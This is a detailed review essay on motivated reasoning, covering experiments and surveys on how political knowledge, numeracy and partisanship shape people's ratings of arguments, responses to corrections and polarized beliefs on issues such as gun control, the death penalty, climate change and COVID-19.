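In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) put every participant in the position of Anna, who learned nothing about the quality of the study because she thought both results equally likely. Thaler recruited about 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk and asked them factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects including crime, refugees, climate change and gun laws. For each question, they gave the number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

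Each participant then received a message saying that the answer was above, or below, that number. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants had to estimate the chance that it came from True News. Someone who considers "above" and "below" equally likely should expect each source to send each message half the time. The message therefore gives them no evidence about its source, whatever they believed beforehand and however strongly they believed it.

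Thaler represents motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

log odds of True News = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + *φ* × motive.

The motive term is positive when a person would like the message to be true and negative when they would like it to be false, and *φ* measures how much such wishes sway them. When the two messages are equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so any difference between responses to welcome and unwelcome messages must come from the last term. For someone who reasons without bias, *φ* is also zero, and the estimate does not change.

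Participants rated messages favouring their party as 9 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to come from True News than messages going against it. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects fell between the two. The effect was significant on eight of the nine political subjects and larger among stronger partisans. A preregistered replication with new participants a year later gave the same main results.

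This is the best evidence in the debate for motivated reasoning proper. Its main weakness is that it relies on people accurately reporting the midpoint of their beliefs. If a Republican gave a figure for refugee crime that was lower than they really believed, "above" would be evidence for True News. Thaler examined this possibility and concluded it was unlikely to explain the results.

The bias was also small. If people otherwise thought the two sources equally likely, a 9-point gap means that each message shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.2. In *Bayesian or biased?*, each signal should have shifted them by a factor of 2. Thaler notes that experiments with informative signals often fail to detect motivated reasoning because people underreact to all kinds of evidence, which can hide a small bias in one direction.

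Small biases can still matter. Thaler's participants tended to trust false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them. They were also more likely to move away from the average answer than towards it after receiving uninformative messages.

Thaler's result supports the claim that people favour their own side, but it does not test whether skill makes this worse. *Mind over bias* (2026) offers better evidence on that question. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues had 504 people in Britain rate 4,963 news messages between them, and they too found motivated reasoning, on political and other topics. Its relationship with cognitive reflection was probably small, and on political topics it was more likely that reflective people showed less of it than that they showed more.

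The 9-point gap also doesn't show that people were protecting their standing in a group, because they may instead have preferred to live in a world where their party was right. In Thaler's model, people distort their beliefs without gaining anything from it, whereas Kahan thinks the bias serves their interests.

### Where prior beliefs come from

Kahan addresses the objection about priors in a 2016 essay that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote. He distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which people give evidence more weight because it matches what they already think. Partisans can misleadingly appear to show confirmation bias, he argues, because a "third variable", the wish to hold beliefs that suit their group, produces both their prior beliefs and their reading of new evidence.

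If Kahan is right that identity shapes prior beliefs, controlling for those beliefs removes part of identity's effect and pushes the estimate down. Imperfect measurement pushes it up, so an adjusted estimate could be too small or too large.

In the large American replication, Stagnaro and colleagues found an 8-point effect of identity after controlling for prior beliefs, and a separate 6-point effect of those beliefs. Neither effect grew with numeracy. These results don't fit the strongest version of either position, which predicts that only one factor would matter once researchers accounted for the other. Errors in measuring either factor could make the other look more important, so these figures are a poor guide to the relative size of the two effects.

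No experiment of this kind can show how people came to hold their prior beliefs. A Republican may doubt gun control because other Republicans do, or may have become a Republican partly because of doubts about gun control. Someone could also have formed a belief out of loyalty years ago and now reason from it honestly. Researchers could try to avoid this problem by choosing an issue on which nobody has an opinion and telling participants, at random, that their party favours one answer. But people may reasonably treat their party's position as evidence, so this would change what they believe as well as what they want to believe.

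### Whether selective checking is motivated reasoning

Even a clear demonstration of amplification would not settle whether selective checking counts as motivated reasoning. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre think it does not, and their case does not require selective checking to be the correct explanation of amplification. They say that as long as it might be, amplification cannot count as extra support for identity-protective cognition. They add that amplification would not support the science comprehension thesis either, since that thesis predicts the opposite pattern.

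Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also consider an objection to their own view. Someone who could easily do a calculation but avoids it for fear of the result seems to be doing something worse than taking an ordinary shortcut. Some philosophers hold that a belief can be unjustified because of evidence that a person should have obtained but did not. On that view, stopping early could be irrational even if the person correctly handles all the evidence they have. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre leave the question open, and note that the shortcuts people use on these tables may be too unreliable to justify a belief anyway.

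Part of this disagreement is about how to define motivated reasoning, and more data will not resolve that part. But whether people check selectively is a factual question. Baker and colleagues found a partisan gap on tables where the first impression was correct, so selective checking cannot fully explain the congeniality effect. Finding out how much it does explain would require a record of how people reached their answers, such as which numbers they looked at and whether they calculated a percentage.

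## Politically knowledgeable people and arguments they disagree with

Researchers made the amplification claim about political knowledge before they made it about numeracy, and they based it on arguments instead of tables. An experimenter can count the people who misread a table, but nobody can say exactly how strong an argument for gun control is, so researchers look for bias in how people rate an argument, how hard they work to refute it and whether their own view becomes more extreme afterward. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. For example, someone can call an argument weak, list four objections to it and still move slightly towards it.

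### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper began this line of research with *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The students rated the studies and reported how their own views had changed, using scales from −8 to 8.

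Reading the same two studies apparently pushed supporters and opponents of the death penalty further apart. Each group thought the study that favoured its own side was the better one. After reading both, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty by 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become less favourable by 1.7.

Earlier in the experiment, when students had seen only a card with a study's main finding, both groups reported moving toward that finding. The card reporting deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty. The other card moved supporters 0.7 points and opponents 0.9 points against it. The groups diverged only after reading about the methods, the criticisms and the researchers' replies, which gave them material to argue with.

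*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, refuted them more extensively and judged them to be weaker. Taber and Lodge expected this disconfirmation bias to be strongest among people who know a lot about politics.

### Taber and Lodge's two tasks

Taber and Lodge ran two laboratory studies at Stony Brook University, with 126 students in the first and 136 in the second. The issues were gun control and affirmative action, which gives some preference to disadvantaged groups in hiring or university admissions. Each student did one task on one issue and a different task on the other, and reported their attitudes before and after.

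In one task, a computer showed students an information board, a grid of 16 hidden arguments labeled only by source, such as the National Rifle Association or a group opposed to handguns. Students could open eight. Taber and Lodge told them to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to other students. The students still tended to open arguments from sources they agreed with, and the most knowledgeable students did so the most.

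In the other task, all the students read the same four arguments for a policy and four against it, and rated how strong each was. They could not choose which arguments to read, so any bias had to come from how they handled them. They gave higher ratings to the arguments they agreed with, despite instructions to put their feelings aside. They also spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with. When they wrote down their thoughts, they mostly attacked those arguments and endorsed the ones they agreed with.

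Attitudes hardened most among students who had started with the strongest views and among the top third on the political quiz.

The comparison between the most and least knowledgeable thirds of the sample used small groups, with 42 students in each third in the first study and about 45 in the second. Only half of them did a given task on a given issue, so a comparison on gun control alone has little more than 20 students on each side. With groups of 42, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. With groups of 21, the difference would have to be almost 0.9, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Taber and Lodge predicted the result and found it in both studies, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But studies of this size give only a rough estimate of how much knowledge matters, and their significant results tend to overstate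 the effect.

Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009), in *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, used eight local and national issues and varied the format of the arguments. They found the same bias against opposing arguments, and it again depended on political sophistication and the strength of people's prior attitudes. The format made no difference. This is evidence that the original result was not peculiar to gun control and affirmative action, though it is not independent evidence, because Taber worked on both papers.

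Other researchers do not appear to have run a large direct replication of the knowledge effect, whereas thousands of people have taken part in replications of the table task. Later experiments have tested parts of Taber and Lodge's account, and their results vary greatly depending on the outcome measured.

### Rating opposing arguments as weak

The bias in ratings is easy to reproduce. In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the death-penalty experiment with the original wording and updated materials (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020). The group that read one study on each side had 118 participants from Mechanical Turk. The next table compares the results. Positive numbers mean that people preferred the study showing deterrence in the first two rows, and that they said they had become more favourable to the death penalty in the last row.

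| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in how well conducted | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Difference in how convincing | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change of view | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

The ratings were almost the same thirty-five years later, with a different kind of participant. The claim that political knowledge increases the bias has not held up as well, although the tests have been small.

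Bardolph and Coulson (2018) ran the closest test, reported in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*. They asked 141 students at the University of California, San Diego, for their views on animal testing and the death penalty. Each student then read three arguments for and three against on one of the two issues, and rated the strength of each. Bardolph and Coulson measured political sophistication with a short quiz and also asked eight factual questions about each issue, such as which species researchers use most often. These questions improve on Taber and Lodge's general quiz, because someone who knows how Congress works may know nothing about laboratory animals.

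Students rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, and this bias was clear. Neither kind of knowledge had a detectable effect on it. Students who cared more about an issue gave more biased ratings, but they also held more extreme opinions, and caring no longer predicted bias once the analysis controlled for those opinions. Caring was almost unrelated to either kind of knowledge (correlations of 0.11 and −0.06). This is mildly reassuring about Taber and Lodge's result because it suggests that their knowledgeable students were not simply the ones who felt most strongly.

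With 141 students, the study was too small to rule out a modest knowledge effect. If the true correlation between knowledge and bias were 0.2, a study this size would fail to detect it about a third of the time. Bardolph and Coulson also kept a factor in their model of the ratings only if it was significant at the 1% level, which made them more likely to miss an effect. And students at a selective university may not differ enough in knowledge for its effect to show.

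Dickinson (2020), in *Deliberation enhances the confirmation bias in politics*, gave 197 students a gun-control task modelled on Taber and Lodge's. The experiment was part of a sleep study in which Dickinson randomly assigned students to sleep either five to six or eight to nine hours a night for a week, on the assumption that rested people have more capacity to deliberate. Conservative students rated arguments for gun rights as stronger than liberal students did, but this bias was no larger among students who were well rested or who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test.

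The title of Dickinson's paper refers to a different outcome, the students' choice of arguments to read. They could pick liberal or conservative ones, as on Taber and Lodge's information board. Strong liberals opened about one fewer gun-rights argument, out of six, than strong conservatives did. Among the 102 students who had thought a lot about gun control, this difference was larger for those who scored higher on the reflection test (p = 0.046) and for those who had slept more (p = 0.062). Both tests are one-tailed, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would double these values, and neither result would be significant. Dickinson did not measure political knowledge, so the study is evidence only about the reflective-thinking version of the amplification claim. It gives that version no support on ratings and very little on what people choose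 to read.

### Arguing against them

Later studies provide much less evidence on whether people argue harder against arguments they disagree with. Large online experiments usually collect ratings or attitudes, because someone has to read and classify every written thought. Bardolph and Coulson had students type their thoughts about half the arguments, and Guess and Coppock asked participants for short essays, but neither paper analyzes what people wrote. The main evidence that knowledgeable people put more effort into refutation therefore still comes from Taber and Lodge's small groups.

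The other measure of effort, reading time, is hard to interpret. A student who spends longer on an opposing argument may be looking for flaws in it, but may also be reading it for the first time. People hear their own side's case often and can skim it, so unfamiliarity alone would make even a reader who was trying to be fair spend longer on the other side's arguments.

The written thoughts do not have this problem, since they show the students' objections directly. But listing objections can be reasonable. Taber and Lodge asked students to judge how strong the arguments were, and looking for flaws is a sensible way to do that. The same students did not look for flaws in arguments they liked, which suggests bias.

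### Ending with a more extreme view

Evidence for the largest claim, that people who read both sides end up further apart, depends heavily on how researchers measure the change. Lord and colleagues asked students to report how much their views had changed. Someone who has just criticized an opposing study may feel more certain and report a large shift, even if they would mark the same point on an attitude scale as before.

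Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and found that people reported becoming more extreme about capital punishment, especially if their views were already extreme. Guess and Coppock reviewed this and other replications and concluded that none had found polarization when comparing attitudes measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between moving from a moderate position to an extreme one and moving from a neutral position to a moderate one. They counted only the first as real polarization and found that it occurred infrequently.

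Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after, so the objection to self-reports does not apply to them, but another objection may. People who give an extreme answer on a survey tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because chance accounts for part of the first answer. Bardolph and Coulson could measure this drift because each student read arguments on only one of the two issues. On the other issue, attitudes moved about 17% of the way back to the centre of the scale.

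This drift could make knowledge look more important than it is. The older research that Kinder summarized found that informed citizens hold more stable opinions, so their answers should drift less. Suppose, for illustration, that knowledgeable students drift 10% of the way to the centre and others drift 25%. Two students who both begin 4 points from the centre would finish at 3.6 and 3.0 without reading anything. If they read arguments between the two measurements and the arguments had no effect, an experimenter would still find that the knowledgeable student had the more extreme view. Drift cannot explain why any group became more extreme than it was at the start. But it could explain some of the difference between the top and bottom thirds, and researchers cannot measure how much if everyone reads arguments.

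In Bardolph and Coulson's study, neither kind of knowledge predicted how attitudes changed. Argument quality, as judged by students in earlier experiments, did predict it (p < 0.005), and so did the bias in each student's own ratings (p = 0.013). Students who rated their opponents' arguments unfairly were therefore less open to them, as Taber and Lodge would expect, but the same students also responded to good arguments.

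### Backlash in large experiments

Guess and Coppock argue that the original death-penalty study was flawed because it gave everyone the same mixed evidence. Measuring the effect of evidence requires randomly assigning people to receive different evidence and comparing the groups. Guess and Coppock ran three such experiments to look for what they call backlash, where information in favour of a position makes people less supportive of it, or information against it makes them more supportive.

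The first experiment surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some participants saw graphs from an invented study showing that states with strict gun laws had fewer gun deaths and injuries, some saw graphs showing that those states had more, and the rest saw no graphs. In the second, 1,169 people on Mechanical Turk watched two videos about the minimum wage, either both on the same side or one on each side. In the third, 686 people read pairs of studies about the death penalty. The last two participant counts come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a list of eight corrections to the article that leave its conclusions unchanged.

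The next table shows the estimated effects, adjusted for participants' characteristics. "Favourable" information supports stricter gun laws, a higher minimum wage or the view that the death penalty deters crime.

| Outcome | Participants | Favourable information | Unfavourable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws | Opponents | +2 points | −3 points |
| Support for stricter gun laws | Supporters | +1 point | −7 points |
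| Preferred minimum wage | Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Preferred minimum wage | Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |
| Belief in deterrence (seven-point scale, per study read) | Opponents | +0.31 | −0.20 |
| Belief in deterrence (seven-point scale, per study read) | Supporters | +0.12 | −0.36 |

The table shows no backlash, which would appear as a minus sign for opponents who received favourable information or a plus sign for supporters who received unfavourable information. Across all outcomes in the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, and 11 were significant at the 5% level. Some of the others were close to zero, particularly on specific gun policies, where the graphs had almost no effect on anyone.

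The death-penalty experiment is especially informative because, when Guess and Coppock analyzed it in the classic way, participants showed the classic pattern of giving biased ratings and saying that mixed evidence had moved them apart. But compared with people who read two inconclusive studies, those who read one on each side were slightly more convinced that the death penalty deters crime, by almost the same amount among supporters (0.28 points) and opponents (0.30). Polarization would require the two groups to move in opposite directions. The margin of error on the difference between them is just under half a point, so they may have diverged slightly, but by far less than the gap of more than five points (on a longer scale) between the changes they reported.

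One result could indicate some polarization. In the minimum-wage experiment, preferred wages varied more among people who watched one pair of opposing videos than among people who watched videos unrelated to the debate (a standard deviation of $4.28 against $2.77). This could happen if some people had moved backward, but also if everyone had moved the right way, some much further than others. Among people who watched the other three pairs of opposing videos, the standard deviations were about $3.

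Guess and Coppock note that theories of motivated reasoning predict backlash mainly among the most politically knowledgeable people and the strongest partisans. They looked for backlash by party, ideology, how extreme people's attitudes were, how important they thought the issue was, and how consistent their views were. They found one instance, among people who considered gun control unimportant, which is the opposite of what the theories predict. It was significant only at the 10% level, and not after correcting for the number of tests. But they did not measure political knowledge, so their experiments do not directly test Taber and Lodge's claim about it.

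Averages could hide a backlash among knowledgeable people, though it would have to be fairly limited. Opponents of a higher minimum wage raised their preferred minimum wage by an average of $0.60 after watching two videos in favour of an increase. If the most knowledgeable third had lowered theirs by $0.60, the rest would have had to raise theirs by $1.20 to produce that average. This is possible, but less knowledgeable opponents would have to be nearly as responsive as people who already supported a higher wage.

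Knowledgeable people might also resist an argument without moving away from it. Guess and Coppock describe a model by the political scientist John Zaller, in which people who follow politics closely are hard to persuade because they know enough to reject messages from the other side. In that model, they would usually keep their views after hearing an opposing argument. An experiment could find that knowledgeable people move less than others, which would support part of Taber and Lodge's theory, without finding that their views harden.

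### Corrections and the backfire effect

Research on factual corrections followed the same course. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler ran four experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, with or without a correction. The corrections often failed to reduce the misperception among people whose politics it suited. In several cases they increased it, which Nyhan and Reifler called a backfire effect. In the best-known example, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had.

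Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported on an early version in which 8,100 people read corrections on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it no longer did when worded more simply. In the final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), Wood and Porter enrolled more than 10,100 people, covered 52 issues and concluded that they could not reliably make any correction backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant improvement on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Partisans therefore responded a little less than moderates, but in the same direction.

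A few findings of backfire have lasted longer. Guess and Coppock cite an experiment in which correcting a vaccine myth made people already wary of vaccination less likely to say they would vaccinate, and a later study that replicated it. They also cite work in which some messages about climate change had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) list eight studies that failed to find or replicate backfire caused by a threat to someone's worldview. They add that, as far as they know, this kind of backfire has appeared only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. Chance would produce that pattern if researchers divided their samples in enough ways.

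These experiments provide little evidence about political knowledge, since the published results compare people by ideology. They also concern beliefs about facts, whereas Taber and Lodge measured attitudes to policies. A person can accept that Iraq had no such weapons and still think the invasion was right. The corrections research therefore weakens the general idea that unwelcome information strengthens the views it contradicts. That idea made the political sophistication effect easy to believe, but the research did not test the effect itself.

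### When calling an argument weak is reasonable

Bias in ratings is the best supported of the three outcomes and the easiest to defend as reasonable. The strength of an argument depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose someone argues for gun control by pointing out that a country with strict gun laws has few murders. A reader who knows that the murder rate was just as low before the laws should find this weak, while a reader who has never heard that objection may reasonably find it strong. If the first reader opposes gun control, an experimenter will record a knowledgeable partisan giving the other side's argument a low rating. The experimenter has no independent measure of the argument's strength to show that the rating is wrong.

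Bardolph and Coulson used the average rating from other students, whose opinions were about evenly divided, as the standard for judging each argument. This average is a fair guide to how a typical student would rate an argument. But someone who knows the subject better should sometimes disagree with it, and the method counts every such disagreement as bias.

The defence applies less well to the death-penalty experiment. One of its two reports compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which result. A student who knew what was wrong with comparing neighbouring states would have had the same objection whether or not the comparison favoured the death penalty, so knowledge of the methods cannot explain why supporters and opponents preferred different studies. Differences in their prior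 beliefs still could, as in the Bayesian account. Taber and Lodge did not match their arguments in this way. The arguments on each side made different points, so a student could know good answers to one set and not the other.

Listing objections is just as defensible as giving a low rating, because a person who knows the objections can list them. Hardening one's opinion is more difficult to justify. Lord and colleagues did not think it irrational to judge new evidence in the light of old beliefs, but they criticized using evidence judged in this way to strengthen those same beliefs. A reader who already knew the objection to the gun-control argument had presumably taken it into account when forming an opinion. Hearing the argument again gives them no reason to become more confident, because that would count the same objection twice.

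The one exception is that hearing only weak arguments from the other side can be evidence against its position if that side had a chance to make its best case. Suppose a reader is 75% sure of a position. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her opponents would have an argument she could not answer if they were right, and a 40% chance if they were wrong. She reads their case and can answer all of it. This outcome is three times as likely if they are wrong (60% against 20%), so her odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and she should now be 90% sure. However, short passages selected for an experiment are a poor guide to the best case anyone could make, so students in these studies should have drawn a much weaker conclusion, if any. The calculation also assumes that she fairly judges which arguments she has answered.

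Knowledge of counterarguments explains harshness towards the other side better than leniency towards one's own, since someone who knows an issue well should also know the flaws in the bad arguments for their own position. In the 1979 ratings, opponents of the death penalty showed more harshness than leniency. On average they gave both studies negative marks for how well the research was done, −0.3 for the one that supported their view and −2.1 for the other. In the 2014 version, opponents gave the study that supported their view a clearly positive mark (2.25).

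Even people's leniency toward their own side's arguments might come from what they have heard, since partisans who follow the news closely may learn many replies to their opponents' arguments and few to their own. An experiment could test this by printing the best available reply under every argument, on both sides, before participants rate them. If knowledgeable people rate opposing arguments as weak only because they already know the replies, their ratings should then be no more one-sided than anyone else's.

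## Surveys in which educated partisans disagree more

Surveys also provide evidence for the amplification claim. They record only what people believe, whereas the experiments with tables and arguments test how people respond to evidence that researchers show them. Researchers plot belief about an issue against education, numeracy or science knowledge, with separate lines for people on the left and right. On some issues the lines move apart as knowledge rises, which *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) calls a funnel pattern. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the lines should come together.

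### Climate change and nuclear power

For their much-cited 2012 paper, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults in January 2010. Respondents rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and answered eight questions about basic science and 14 about numbers. The researchers combined the science and number results into one score. They grouped people by worldview instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social ranks and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" take the opposite view on both.

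On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with the knowledge score among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the two groups was widest among the most knowledgeable people.

These correlations are tiny. The published regression model implies a gap in concern of about 4.7 points between typical members of the two groups when both score one standard deviation below average in science knowledge, and about 5.6 points when both score one above. The gap among people who knew little science was therefore more than four-fifths as large as the gap among those who knew more. Letting the effect of worldview vary with knowledge explained only about an additional 0.3% of the variation in concern, and the improvement was barely significant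 (p ≈ 0.045).

The survey also asked about nuclear power, and the gap again widened with knowledge. More knowledgeable people in both groups were less worried, but concern fell faster among hierarchical individualists, so the gap widened without the two sides moving in opposite directions.

Kahan and colleagues offered identity-protective reasoning as their provisional explanation of these results and said that it needed experimental testing.

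### Topics with and without the funnel

Drummond and Fischhoff tested whether more educated liberals and conservatives disagree more on six topics, using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. They measured education by respondents' highest qualification, whether respondents had taken science courses at both high school and college, and a test of science literacy. The next table shows where the gap between liberals and conservatives was significantly wider (p < 0.01) among more educated people.

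| Topic | Participants | Highest qualification | Science courses | Science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | No clear change |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Climate change | 141 | No clear change | Wider | Wider |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
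| Genetically modified foods | 835 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The results for religion were similar. The gap between religious liberals and fundamentalists widened significantly in six of nine tests on stem cells, the Big Bang and evolution, and in none of the tests on the other topics.

The effects were again small in the large samples. On stem cells, the widening accounted for 1% to 2% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. On climate change, the two statistically significant effects accounted for 5% and 10%, but these are probably overestimates because the sample had only 141 people.

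### Immigration in an Italian city

In 2019, researchers in Trento, in northern Italy, invited 2,008 randomly selected residents to take a survey about immigration, and 551 completed it. In *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, Savadori, Dickson and colleagues (2022) again grouped people by worldview. They averaged each person's answers to 13 questions into a score on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a more favourable view of immigration. The averages below come from an earlier version of the paper, by Savadori, Espa and Dickson (2020).

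| Numeracy questions correct | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 3.06 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 3.12 | 2.99 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 2.84 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 2.93 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3.91 | 3.14 | 0.76 |

The reversed gap in the top row means little, because very few people can have scored zero on a test where the average was 3.2 and the standard deviation 1.1. At higher scores the gap widens, mainly because egalitarian communitarians become more favourable. In the final version's model, each extra correct answer is associated with a view 0.12 points more favourable among egalitarian communitarians and 0.02 points less favourable among hierarchical individualists. The difference between those slopes is significant (−0.14, standard error 0.06). Results were similar for economic and scientific knowledge.

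Savadori and colleagues write in their abstract that knowledgeable hierarchical individualists were more concerned about immigration than less knowledgeable ones, but in their results this group's concern barely changes with knowledge. If numerate people were using their skill to build a better case for their own side, concern should change with skill on both sides.

### COVID-19 and verbal ability

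COVID-19 let researchers watch opinions form on a new subject. Shoots-Reinhard, Goodwin and colleagues (2021), in *Ability-related political polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic*, questioned 1,267 Americans in five waves between February and July 2020. Liberals reported more distress and saw more risk than conservatives, and both differences were larger among people with greater verbal ability. The researchers found a similar pattern for perceived risk in a nationally representative panel of 4,494 people.

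Numeracy was a much poorer predictor. According to Savadori and colleagues' summary, numeracy seemed to widen the political gap only when the analysis left out verbal ability. People who are good with numbers also tend to be good with words, so in surveys that measure only numeracy, an effect of verbal ability may look like an effect of numeracy. Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues, who include Ellen Peters, a co-author of the original table experiment, conclude that polarization in these surveys may depend on verbal knowledge and not, as motivated numeracy holds, on selective use of quantitative skill.

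In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) compared countries that faced the same virus but had different politics. They combined measures of science knowledge, numeracy, cognitive reflection and resistance to impressive-sounding nonsense into one score. In the United States, higher scores did not go with more political polarization in March 2020, but there was limited evidence that they did in December. In all three countries and across party lines, people with higher scores held fewer false beliefs about the virus and were less hesitant about vaccination.

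### Seventeen issues at once

Studies of one or two famous controversies cannot show how often partisan disagreement grows with cognitive sophistication. For *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres therefore surveyed two samples, of 691 and 1,018 Americans, about 17 statements that a separate group of Americans had judged politically divisive. The topics included vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and the heritability of IQ. The researchers measured sophistication by cognitive reflection, open-mindedness about evidence and resistance to nonsense.

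With two parties and two samples, each issue has four correlations between skill and the scientific view, making 68 in total:

| Relationship with skill | Correlations |
|---|---|
| More skilled people were closer to the scientific view | 40 |
| No significant relationship | 22 |
| More skilled people were further from the scientific view | 6 |

Three of the six negative correlations concern the statement that some transgender people return to their original gender. The statement is true, but a careful reader might reject it for suggesting that many do. The other three come from Republicans in the larger sample, on climate change (−0.16), evolution (−0.15) and the Big Bang (−0.21). The correlations for Democrats on those topics were positive, so greater skill was associated with opposite views in the two parties. This pattern appeared in only three of 34 tests, and never in the smaller sample.

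For Pennycook and colleagues, the proper test of identity-protective cognition is whether the two parties' beliefs move in opposite directions as skill increases. The amplification claim requires only that the gap between the parties grow, which can happen even if one party's beliefs stay the same. The study's data are more mixed by that standard. Comparing the correlations with each party's average position suggests that the gap grew with skill in both samples on five issues: climate change, evolution, the Big Bang, gender ambiguity and whether sexism explains the wage gap.

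They reply that finding no relationship between skill and belief in one party is weak evidence, because it can have many causes. On acupuncture, for example, greater skill was associated with more scepticism only among Democrats in one sample and only among Republicans in the other, although the parties did not disagree about acupuncture overall. This is a good reason to distrust a single significant interaction, but it does less to explain the five issues where the same pattern appeared in both samples.

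The researchers also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 people in the analysis. Participants rated their agreement with six arguments on a 100-point scale. The gap in agreement between arguments that suited their party and arguments that did not was wider among people who answered every cognitive reflection question correctly than among people who answered none, by 25 points in the first experiment and 32 points in the second. Because participants rated how much they agreed, they may have been reporting their existing opinions of climate change, as in the survey funnel.

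Some participants were told to view the arguments "through a political lens". Among them, the differences of 25 and 32 points fell to about 9 and 5, though the first reduction was not quite significant (p = 0.082). Less reflective people became more divided, perhaps because they had not been thinking of the arguments as political. More reflective people became less divided, whereas the instruction should have divided them further if skilled people are further apart because they think more politically. The instruction may have alerted them to a bias that they then tried to suppress.

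### Other reasons for the lines to separate

A survey records what people believe, and they could have reached those beliefs in several ways. Well-informed people usually hear more of what their own party says. Suppose everyone starts undecided on an issue, and each report from a trusted source multiplies the odds they give to the answer it favours by 1.2. After each hears two reports from their own side, a person in one party is 59% sure of an answer and a person in the other is 41% sure of it. For a better-informed pair who have each heard ten reports, the figures are 86% and 14%. The gap is 72 points instead of 18, although everyone responds to a report in the same way. They may be wrong not to allow for hearing only one side, but people can make that mistake without wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

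The COVID-19 surveys fit this explanation. Dolan (2021), writing about the five-wave study for the news site PsyPost in *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*, reports that liberals and conservatives with higher verbal ability were also more likely to choose news from their own side. In the three-country study, American sceptics about the virus tended to distrust liberal news outlets and trust conservative ones. The lack of a funnel on nanotechnology also fits. Religious fundamentalists were less favourable to it, but Drummond and Fischhoff note that religious groups had not publicized their positions enough for most people, however well educated, to know them.

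Partisans may choose news that suits their views because of motivated reasoning, so exposure and motivated reasoning can overlap as explanations. But preferring certain newspapers is a different problem from misreading the evidence in them, and would need a different remedy.

Informed people also have more consistent political views, which makes them easier to classify correctly as left or right. Suppose the true gap between left and right is the same at every level of knowledge, but researchers misclassify 15% of less knowledgeable people and 8% of more knowledgeable ones. With two sides of equal size, the measured gap is 70% of the true gap in the less knowledgeable group and 84% in the other. The gap therefore appears to be a fifth larger among more knowledgeable people, the same increase as in the 2010 climate survey. People can also choose a party that matches their beliefs, and those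 who follow politics are better able to do so.

Worldview scales add a complication because they measure opinions close to those they are supposed to explain. Someone who thinks the government interferes too much has an obvious reason to resist climate regulation. People who have thought more about politics may simply be quicker to connect the two.

The results also depend on how people understood the questions. The General Social Survey's question on stem cells asked both whether the research is worthwhile and whether the government should pay for it. Its climate question asked people to assume that the climate is changing and then say how concerned they were. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may have noticed such problems more often, though the effect on their answers is unclear.

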